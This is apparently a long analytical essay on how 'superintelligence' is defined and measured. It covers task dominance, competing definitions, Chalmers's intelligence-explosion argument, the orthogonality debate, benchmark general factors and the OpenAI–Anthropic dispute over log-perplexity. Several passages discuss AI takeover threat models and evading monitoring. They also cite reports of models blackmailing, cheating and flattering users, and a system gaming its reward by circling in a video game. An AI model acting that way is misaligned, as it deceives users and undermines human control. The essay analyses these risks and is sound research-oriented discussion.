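"Nobody will ever build a superintelligence" is easier to refute than "somebody eventually will", because a single machine would disprove the first and no number of years without one would disprove the second. Adding a date makes a prediction testable only if the prediction is also definite. Coxon warns that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but if everyone is alive in 2030, people will still be able to say that it could have. A reply quoted in the LessWrong discussion *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*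 reasonably argues that Bostrom's book is unfalsifiable only in the weak sense that almost every book is, though bold near-term predictions that came true would have made it more impressive.

Ceglowski sometimes did what he criticized believers for doing, which was to give imagined minds whatever traits his argument needed. He suggested that any mind much smarter than a person might be crippled by despair, and that an AI built to make paperclips would probably write poems about them, though he was partly joking. His claim that AI risk was inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology" was stronger, but he made it in 2016, and experiments like the one with Stockfish show that some parts of the subject can now be tested.

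One of Barnett and colleagues' main claims is also hard to falsify. Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases of AI models blackmailing, cheating and flattering users as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human behaviors, but people have behaved badly in so many ways that nearly any misconduct by an AI would count as human. Barnett and colleagues accept that models act strangely when users feed them inputs designed to break their safeguards, but say this reveals little about how a superintelligence would behave in other conditions. Their other main claim is easier to test. They say developers have made AI more controllable by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them. If new models became harder to control despite many rounds of fixes, that would be evidence against this claim.

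## Defining superintelligence by the tasks at which it beats people

Defenders of the concept can accept most of what Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel say against a single scale of intelligence and still define "superintelligence" by a list of tasks. If a machine does better than people at every task on the list, it is ahead of them however anyone adds up the results.

### Ahead at every task

The imaginary systems A and B, whose ranking depended on how much mathematics counted, make this easier to see. Now add a better one, System D:

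| System | Mathematics | Driving | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 95 | 70 | 65 |

D beats A by 5, 30 and 25 points, and beats B by 35, 10 and 5. A weighted average of several gaps can't be smaller than the smallest of them, so D leads both systems by at least 5 points under any weighting. Decision theorists say that one system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at some, so D dominates both A and B.

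Dominance requires only that the scores on each task can be ordered, as minerals are on the Mohs scale of hardness. Someone could square every mathematics score or replace the driving scores with ranks, and D would still dominate A and B. The mathematician Olle Häggström applies this idea to intelligence in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He calls intelligence multidimensional and says that increasing it means gaining on one or more dimensions without losing on any other. He also thinks AI could destroy humanity, so a person can hold that belief without assuming that intelligence fits on a single scale.

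Dominance leaves A and B unranked, but defenders don't need to rank all minds. They claim that some future machine would dominate people as D dominates A, which could be true even if no one can rank squirrels against octopuses.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Suppose D's 95 in mathematics is the average of 100 in algebra and 90 in geometry, while A's 90 is the average of 85 in algebra and 95 in geometry. If the laboratory lists algebra and geometry separately, A is ahead in geometry and D no longer dominates it, although neither system has changed. Longer and finer lists make such exceptions more likely. If a machine had a 99 per cent chance of beating people at each task, independently of the others, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of winning at all of 100 tasks and almost no chance of winning at all of 1,000. Real abilities aren't independent, so the true odds would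 be better, but a single weakness would still prevent dominance. Bostrom sensibly required superiority only in "virtually all" domains.

If people still beat the machine in some domains, the overall comparison again depends on how the domains are weighted, though not much if these exceptions are few. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) illustrates Bostrom's definition with a chart of 20 domains in which the machine is ahead of people in 17. If it led by 30 points in each of the 17 and trailed by 30 in each of the other three, people would score higher overall only if those three carried more than half of the total weight, compared with 15 per cent under equal weights.

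Dominance also doesn't depend on the size of the lead. Sotos uses the word "savant" for software that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. In his chart, a person working with a savant does at least as well as the person alone in every domain and better in two, so the pair dominates the person. By the same reasoning, a clerk with a calculator dominates the same clerk without one, and nobody would call that superintelligence.

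Anyone who defines superintelligence this way has to specify how far ahead of people the machine must be. They can measure the lead separately for each task in whatever unit suits it, such as rating points in chess or the number of programmers needed to match the machine's output. Counting how often judges prefer the machine's work is simpler, but it can make a small lead look large, because a machine that is always slightly better could win every comparison.

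### Whom, at what, and by how much

Existing definitions differ on all three points. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call to prohibit the technology, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person taken separately or everyone working together. The second standard is much higher, because a machine might write better code than any programmer and still not match a software company with 10,000 employees.

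In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans, which is a harder standard than outperforming individuals. This raises the question of what counts as one system, since they include large collectives of AI agents among the possible routes to superintelligence. They estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software running on it, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for another decade, developers could run more copies of an AI system than there are people on Earth for every copy they can run today. A system could then outperform an organization partly through the number of its copies, at least on work that many copies can share, though numbers would help less with a problem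 that needs one very good idea.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. "All cognitive tasks" includes crosswords and jokes, which have little to do with who holds power. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers economically valuable work, which leaves out anything nobody pays for. A narrower definition counts only the abilities that would help a system gain control. Bostrom called these "cognitive superpowers" in his 2014 book, and Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung finds it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity by being better than people in some strategically important domains, and points out that such an AI need not be a superintelligence.

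Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the tasks differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define superintelligence by performance on problems of prediction and of steering events towards a chosen outcome, excluding problems where people already do about as well as possible. This exception is reasonable, since even a perfect player can't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe.

Company leaders have their own definitions. Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft's AI division, says in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that people often regard AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond this. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface a remote worker would have, including internet access and the ability to order materials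 and direct experiments. Amodei's definition includes some power as well as capability, in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, defines his term "transformative AI" by its effects rather than by comparison with people. Jasmine Sun quotes him in her survey of definitions, *agi (disambiguation)*.

| Term | Whom it must beat | At what | By how much |
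|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Bostrom, in *agi (disambiguation)*) | A typical human | Most human professions | At least equal |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Humans | Most economically valuable work | Any margin |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Smarter |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |
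| Superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Any human | Almost all prediction and steering problems that leave room to improve | Much more capable |
| Superintelligence (Suleyman) | Humans | All tasks | Far beyond |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Large organizations | A very broad range of tasks | Any margin |
| Strong superintelligence (Bostrom) | All of present humanity together | Intellectual capability overall | Vastly |
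| AI able to overpower humanity (Dung) | Humanity | Some strategically important domains | Enough to win |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Nobody | No particular task | Effects at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution |

None of these definitions specifies what tools the people may use, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies until a defender states whether those people can use AI. The answer will change how soon any machine qualifies as superintelligent.

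Unlike the other terms, "transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky deliberately left open that a system might transform the world while lacking many human abilities, so the definition can cover AI that is strong at some tasks and weak at others. A large number of narrow programs might qualify together. The term suits someone who wants to know when to expect upheaval and doesn't care what causes it. It is less useful for explaining the upheaval, because "transformative AI would transform the world" is true by definition. Calling AI transformative also doesn't imply that it would be hard to control, since the industrial revolution was transformative in this sense and its machines couldn't outwit people.

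### An explosion that needs only one ability

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can be made without a general notion of intelligence, although it seems to need more than a list of tasks because it describes intelligence itself growing from one generation of machines to the next. Chalmers restates the argument formally, using an ability G that builds more of itself and another ability H that people care about. This formal version makes the argument's assumptions easier to inspect.

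He assigns each system a number for its level of G, and a second number, G′, for the highest level of G in any system it could build. G might be programming ability, in which case G′ is the ability of the best programmer that the system could create. Chalmers then assumes two things:

- People can build a system with more G than they have themselves.
- In the line of systems that follows, whenever G rises by some proportion, G′ rises by at least the same proportion.

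Suppose the first machine has 1.1 times as much G as its human makers. It can build a successor with at least 1.1 times its own G, or at least 1.21 times the human level, and so on. The nth generation has at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, which passes 100 times at the 49th generation.

The link between G and H can be much weaker. Chalmers requires only that, for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. In his example, a 100-fold increase in H takes a 1,000-fold increase in G. If G grows by 10 per cent per generation, this would take 73 generations instead of 49, so H would still explode, but later.

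Chalmers loosens the assumptions further. They need to hold only within one kind of system, such as a particular family of designs, and only for enough generations to get far beyond people. G also doesn't have to come with H directly, as long as it comes with the ability to build systems that have H. His example is happiness. Better designers are probably not happier, but they might be better at designing happy machines.

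The formal version also shows that Good assumed different abilities would improve together. Chalmers lists abilities whose explosion would matter to people, including doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and bringing about world peace. Many or most of them don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they depend in the right way on an ability that does. Machines could become extremely good at programming without getting much better at waging war or making peace. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, but he suspects that enough abilities will be correlated for an explosion to be interesting.

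Benthall also replaces general intelligence with particular abilities, but he is more skeptical and thinks self-modification alone is unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion. He argues that an explosion requires improvement only in the domains involved in improving intelligence, and that improving in any domain partly means predicting better in it. To predict better, a system that reasons by updating probabilities could calculate more accurately until its calculations were exact, or faster up to the limit of its hardware. It could not intelligently revise its starting assumptions, because by definition these don't come from evidence. It could also gather better data, but not just by rewriting its own code.

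These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that machines would reach them near human level. Chalmers's argument also allows a machine to get new hardware and data for its successors. Benthall grants that the difficulty of getting these depends on the system's surroundings, and that his case is not decisive. Still, he and Chalmers could argue productively about whether gains in prediction or programming ability lead to further gains, without agreeing on what intelligence is.

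### Two kinds of intelligence in one argument

An argument equivocates when one of its words changes meaning partway through. An example is "A feather is light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." Each premise is true in some sense of "light", but no single sense makes both true.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard case for AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, makes this mistake with "intelligence". They reconstruct the case like this:

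1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

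Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but with a different sense of "intelligence" in each. They argue that the claim about control requires general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. People with general intelligence can step back from what they are doing and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the thesis applies only to that part.

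Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they see no reason why the machine would keep an absurd goal. A person raised to count grains of sand could reconsider, so a mind that greatly exceeded people's should be able to do so too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they don't see why the machine would be dangerous. Chess programs are already far better than people at finding means to an end, but only within the game. To become a threat, a program would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can have those thoughts couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning.

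They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes. But the comparison partly undermines their argument, because someone can be very flexible in pursuing a fixed goal. Their general may give up one battle to win the war without ever asking whether the war is worth winning.

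This is close to Häggström's reply. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he sees no need for two kinds of intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, meaning those it pursues for their own sake, and thinks it sometimes would. But it would have to judge any new goal by the goal it started with. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips would evaluate whether giving up that goal would lead to more paperclips, and usually it wouldn't.

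There are exceptions, as in one of his stories, where a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The AI also offers 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The machine agrees because doing so will result in more paperclips.

Häggström admits his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind. That assumption could fail if moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, so he thinks this possibility reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

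Dung argues that skill at moral reasoning is different from caring about morality. Bostrom's thesis allows a superintelligence to write the best ethics papers in the world, as long as it might not want to act on them. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having some motivation to avoid it. Dung replies that even on this view, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. These philosophers would conclude only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgment, which wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

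Dung also cites how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as it can, and developers can choose almost any reward. One system learned to earn points in a video game by going around in circles instead of playing as intended. So in current systems, skill and goals seem to vary independently. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks using any reward they chose.

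The replies show that a machine could be both extremely capable and indifferent to people, but not how likely this is. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations may be connected to learning other things. If so, most highly intelligent systems might turn out decent, even though an indecent one is possible. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers of arguing only that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then treating hostility as likely. That would be a second equivocation, and defining intelligence more carefully wouldn't fix it.

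A list of tasks does fix the equivocation that Müller and Cannon describe, because both premises can then use the same sense of intelligence. One premise is that developers may build AI that outperforms people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and scientific research, and that people could not control it. The other is that a system this good at those tasks could still have harmful goals. The list can also include ethical reasoning, since the machine may excel at it without caring about the answers. Critics can still reject either premise, but they would have to argue that it is false.

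### From paid work to taking control

A result that holds for one list of tasks may not hold for another. System D dominated A on mathematics, driving and conversation. Suppose D then scores 30 on persuasion and A scores 50. D would still lead if all four tasks were weighted equally, but A would be better for anyone who cares mostly about persuasion, and no one could have predicted this from the original three scores.

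An argument about AI can make the same mistake:

1. AI is superintelligent if it outperforms people at nearly all economically valuable cognitive work.
2. Developers will probably build superintelligent AI, because AI keeps improving on tests of such work.
3. A superintelligent AI whose goals conflicted with ours would outwit us and take control.
4. So developers will probably build AI that would take control if its goals conflicted with ours.

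The claim about taking control sounds right to anyone who has Bostrom's strong superintelligence in mind, but the argument's definition of superintelligence is based on paid work. Being able to do most people's jobs better than they do is not the same as being able to defeat a government.

Here is a repaired version without the word:

1. Developers will probably build AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically valuable cognitive work.
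2. AI that can do this will probably also outperform people, including governments and companies with their own AI, at strategy, persuasion, hacking and whatever else decides who is in control.
3. AI that outperforms them at those things, has enough resources, and has goals that conflict with theirs will probably take control.
4. So there is a serious chance that developers will build AI that would take control if it had enough resources and conflicting goals.

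The repaired argument needs an extra empirical premise, that a system better than people at paid work would also be better than them at gaining control. The original argument assumed this without stating it. The repaired argument's conclusion also has to be weaker. Someone who gave each of the three steps a 75 per cent chance, assuming the steps before it, would give all three together only about a 42 per cent chance.

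The best reason to believe the extra premise is that people are already paid to do a lot of strategic work, as generals, lobbyists, salespeople and security testers. AI that outperformed people at all paid work would therefore outperform them at persuasion and hacking too. But OpenAI's definition covers only "most" economically valuable work, and even "nearly all" leaves room for exceptions. Generals and political strategists are a tiny part of any workforce, so a system could be better than people at 99 per cent of paid work and still be poor at the strategic work that matters most here.

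Developers also have more trouble training AI for some strategic tasks than for others. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs, so an AI can practice programming millions of times. Nobody can rerun an election with a different campaign to see which works better. Hacking is much more like programming, because it is clear whether an attack succeeded. I would therefore not be surprised if AI became superhuman at breaking into computers long before it became superhuman at politics.

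The comparison with governments and companies also matters. *agi (disambiguation)* points out that markets and institutions already stop extremely smart, powerful and well-funded individuals from taking over. This is good evidence that being smarter than any other person isn't enough to take over, but weaker evidence about a system that could outperform whole institutions or run as thousands of coordinated copies, since no individual has ever been able to do either.

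Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing strategic abilities directly. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability before release, so it didn't have to infer that ability from how well the model wrote software. Persuasion is also fairly easy to test on volunteers. Long-term strategy against a determined opponent is much harder to test, so researchers still have to judge how far success at other tasks carries over to it.

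## Whether AI abilities rise together enough for one number

An AI's success at paid work is evidence of its skill at strategy or persuasion only if different abilities tend to rise together. Researchers can measure how much they do, because hundreds of language models have taken the same tests. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*, that contributed to performance in all of them.

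### How to extract a general factor

The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. For every pair of tests, a researcher calculates a correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if there is no such tendency. The researcher then looks for one quantity that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. Factor analysis, a standard way to do this, treats each score as the sum of two parts:

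score = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test

If the scores on every test have the same spread, the square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (a measure of how much the scores differ between models) that the factor explains. For example, a loading of 0.8 means the factor explains 64 per cent of the variance. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model.

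If every pair among five tests has a correlation of 0.8, the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 5 of the variance, or 84 per cent. If the tests were unrelated, it would explain 20 per cent, which is one test's share.

The more strongly abilities are correlated, the less the choice of weights matters for ranking the models in the table, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel may be right that no weighting is uniquely correct. If one laboratory weights these five tests equally and another counts only the first, their rankings will still be similar, because their totals have a correlation of about 0.92. If the tests were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.45.

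A general factor wouldn't show that the models have a single underlying capacity. Suppose scores on a coding test and a law test both rise by 10 points a year because developers work on both. Individual models differ from the trend by about 5 points on each test, but a model that is unusually good at coding for its date is no more likely than others released then to be good at law. Among models released on the same day, the correlation is zero. Among models released evenly over three and a half years, it is about 0.8, because the newer models are better at both. Height and arithmetic skill are similarly correlated among children of different ages, because both increase as children grow up.

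The method also can't detect when every model lacks an ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI test that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed. If every model scores zero, the scores have no variance, so they can't reduce the share of variance that the general factor explains. A factor might therefore account for nearly all the differences between models that all share a serious weakness.

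### What the studies found

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting text). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the earlier study used 29 models and a collection of tests called HELM. Comprehension explained the most, at 33 per cent of the variance that the tests shared. But it was correlated with the other two factors, at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling. It also had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size, so larger models tended to comprehend better.

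In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models and found one factor that contributed to every test, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6 per cent of the variance. Larger models scored higher on it, with diminishing returns. In their subtitle, Ilić and Gignac ask whether such results indicate general intelligence or achievement. A general factor in test scores fits either explanation, because a student who has memorized past exam papers in every subject will also do well in all of them, and language models are trained on many past exam papers. Chollet draws a similar distinction between having skills and being able to acquire new ones efficiently.

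More recent studies have found a larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. It compared the results with random data to check how many factors would appear by chance, and the comparison supported only one factor. That factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper concludes that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes a set of more basic cognitive tasks to supplement them.

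The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), where the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance and the second 7 per cent. The analysis covered only 19 models and five benchmarks, two of which test mathematics. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks, and including it might have lowered the 90 per cent figure. But a weak correlation can also arise when a test has become too easy. If nearly every recent model gets nearly full marks on HumanEval, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

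All four percentages show that abilities are far from independent, but they come from different models, tests and methods, so they don't show that the general factor has grown since 2023. Even when a factor explains 75 per cent of the variance, knowing a model's position on it only halves our typical error in predicting the model's score on one of the tests, because the error shrinks with the square root of the unexplained share.

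### Epoch AI's index and what it leaves out

Few models have taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) solves both problems with a statistical model that puts the capability of AI systems and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Roughly, the expected score is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If a is 0.1, a system 10 points more capable scores about 73 per cent, and one 20 points more capable about 88 per cent. Two systems that have never taken the same test can still be compared on C, as long as other systems have taken both tests.

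The research group Epoch AI uses this method to build its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ratios between scores aren't meaningful, just as they aren't for temperatures in Celsius.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single-number index predicts models' benchmark scores very well. If benchmarks were mostly unrelated, its predictions would often be far from the real scores. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference is good evidence that models don't just have separate abilities for separate subjects.

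If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The figure may also overstate how closely abilities go together in models of the same age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates correlate more strongly because "models separated by years differ on almost any task", much like the coding and law tests above. Its example is FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. The overall correlation between the two is high, but current models differ in how they do on them.

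Removing the general factor also leaves a pattern that isn't just noise. Epoch AI's post calls it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same ECI could differ in how Claude-like they are and have different strengths. For an employer choosing between two such current models, this pattern may be more useful than the index.

A strong general factor may arise because training a model on one kind of task, such as programming, makes it better at others, such as law. It may also arise because companies train their models on both at the same time. Only the first explanation would give us reason to expect improvement at tasks nobody trains for. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train a model on one kind of task and test it on others.

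### OpenAI's case for log-perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that doesn't depend on benchmarks at all. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict text that they did not train on, using log-perplexity:

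log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it), summed over N tokens

The p in this formula is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1, its log-perplexity would be 0, so lower is better. Pachocki published the results for OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a log-perplexity of 0.986, GPT-4 had 0.913, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had 0.761. The full list appears in 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), which explains that GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra between 2.1.

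Pachocki's best argument is that this measure stays useful as benchmarks become outdated. Today's tests would reveal almost nothing about GPT-2 or GPT-3, and models were already close to full marks on the tests from that period by the time GPT-4 arrived. He also links the measure to abilities people care about. OpenAI tests its models on unsolved mathematical problems, and it began to get groundbreaking results with a model that had a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says nobody knows what they will be. OpenAI already has an internal model at 0.732.

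That uncertainty is a serious limitation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on this scale. Knowing afterwards that major mathematics arrived at 0.76 doesn't let anyone predict what will arrive at 0.70, or whether another company's model would do mathematics at the same level.

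The measure also depends on details unrelated to capability, such as how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total log loss of 900, but one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900 longer ones. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.9 per token and the second has 1.0. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible because the sample of text was small.

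In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it fell only from 0.913 to 0.888. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If he is right, log-perplexity did not reflect most of what made GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4.

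### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own curve and a critique of the proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't measure what a model gains from that training. His objections are to using loss as a basis for common limits on development, but this one applies equally to using it as a measure of capability.

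Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures with which Kaplan made the point. They combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

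Anthropic's index is not public, so outsiders can't fully check these scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on an Anthropic model card, the internal version adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. But the public index supports the main point. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.67 and o3 147.06, and the margins of error don't overlap. Epoch AI also found that since September 2024 the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

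Kaplan's figures also partly support Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss may therefore rank models quite well when their later training is similar. Kaplan says that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that predicts text very well is at least fairly capable, but later training may have greatly improved one that predicts it less well.

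In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress is not reflected in lower loss. He examined 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Log-perplexity and release date together explained 90 per cent of the variance in the models' ECI. Among models with the same log-perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have happened with no improvement in loss. That estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

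Critics had questioned OpenAI's choice of text because recent models train on more code, so they might predict OpenAI's code better without being better overall. Ivanov measured log-perplexity on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of text made little difference to his result. This supports using log-perplexity as a measure of pretraining, although not of everything a model can do.

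Two measures of the same models can disagree about whether progress is speeding up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 METR research note on why OpenAI's log-perplexity breaks sharply from its earlier trend while the ECI does not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. A benchmark score reflects this ability, whereas log-perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text that someone else has written.

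Pachocki accepts much of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the failure to count advances outside pretraining. It adds that developers could manipulate log-perplexity. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its log-perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that occur. Kaplan's alternative combines three measures: overall capability after all training (using, for example, the ECI), how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He wants the last two in addition to the general score, which suggests that he doesn't trust that score to predict the abilities that matter most for safety.

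### Exam questions and freelance jobs

Composite scores can hide how unevenly a system performs. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 74.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions with definite answers, drawn from many academic disciplines. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges consider an AI agent's work on real, paid freelance projects at least as good as the human professional's.

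We can't measure unevenness by subtracting one score from the other, because harder exam questions would lower the first score without any change in the model. The scores also involve different comparisons with people. Almost any individual would do much worse than 74 per cent on the exam, since nobody is an expert in every discipline it covers. On each freelance project, the model's work is compared with that of someone who does that kind of work for a living.

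If a second professional of equal skill did the same Remote Labor Index projects, their work would be at least as good as the original in somewhat more than half of cases, since ties count as successes. That rate, rather than full marks, is the right standard for human performance, so Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent is closer to professional level than it looks. But we can't tell from the average whether Fable 5.2 is slightly worse than professionals at everything, or excellent at some kinds of project and useless at others. An agency that wanted to hand over its animation work would need the score for animation.

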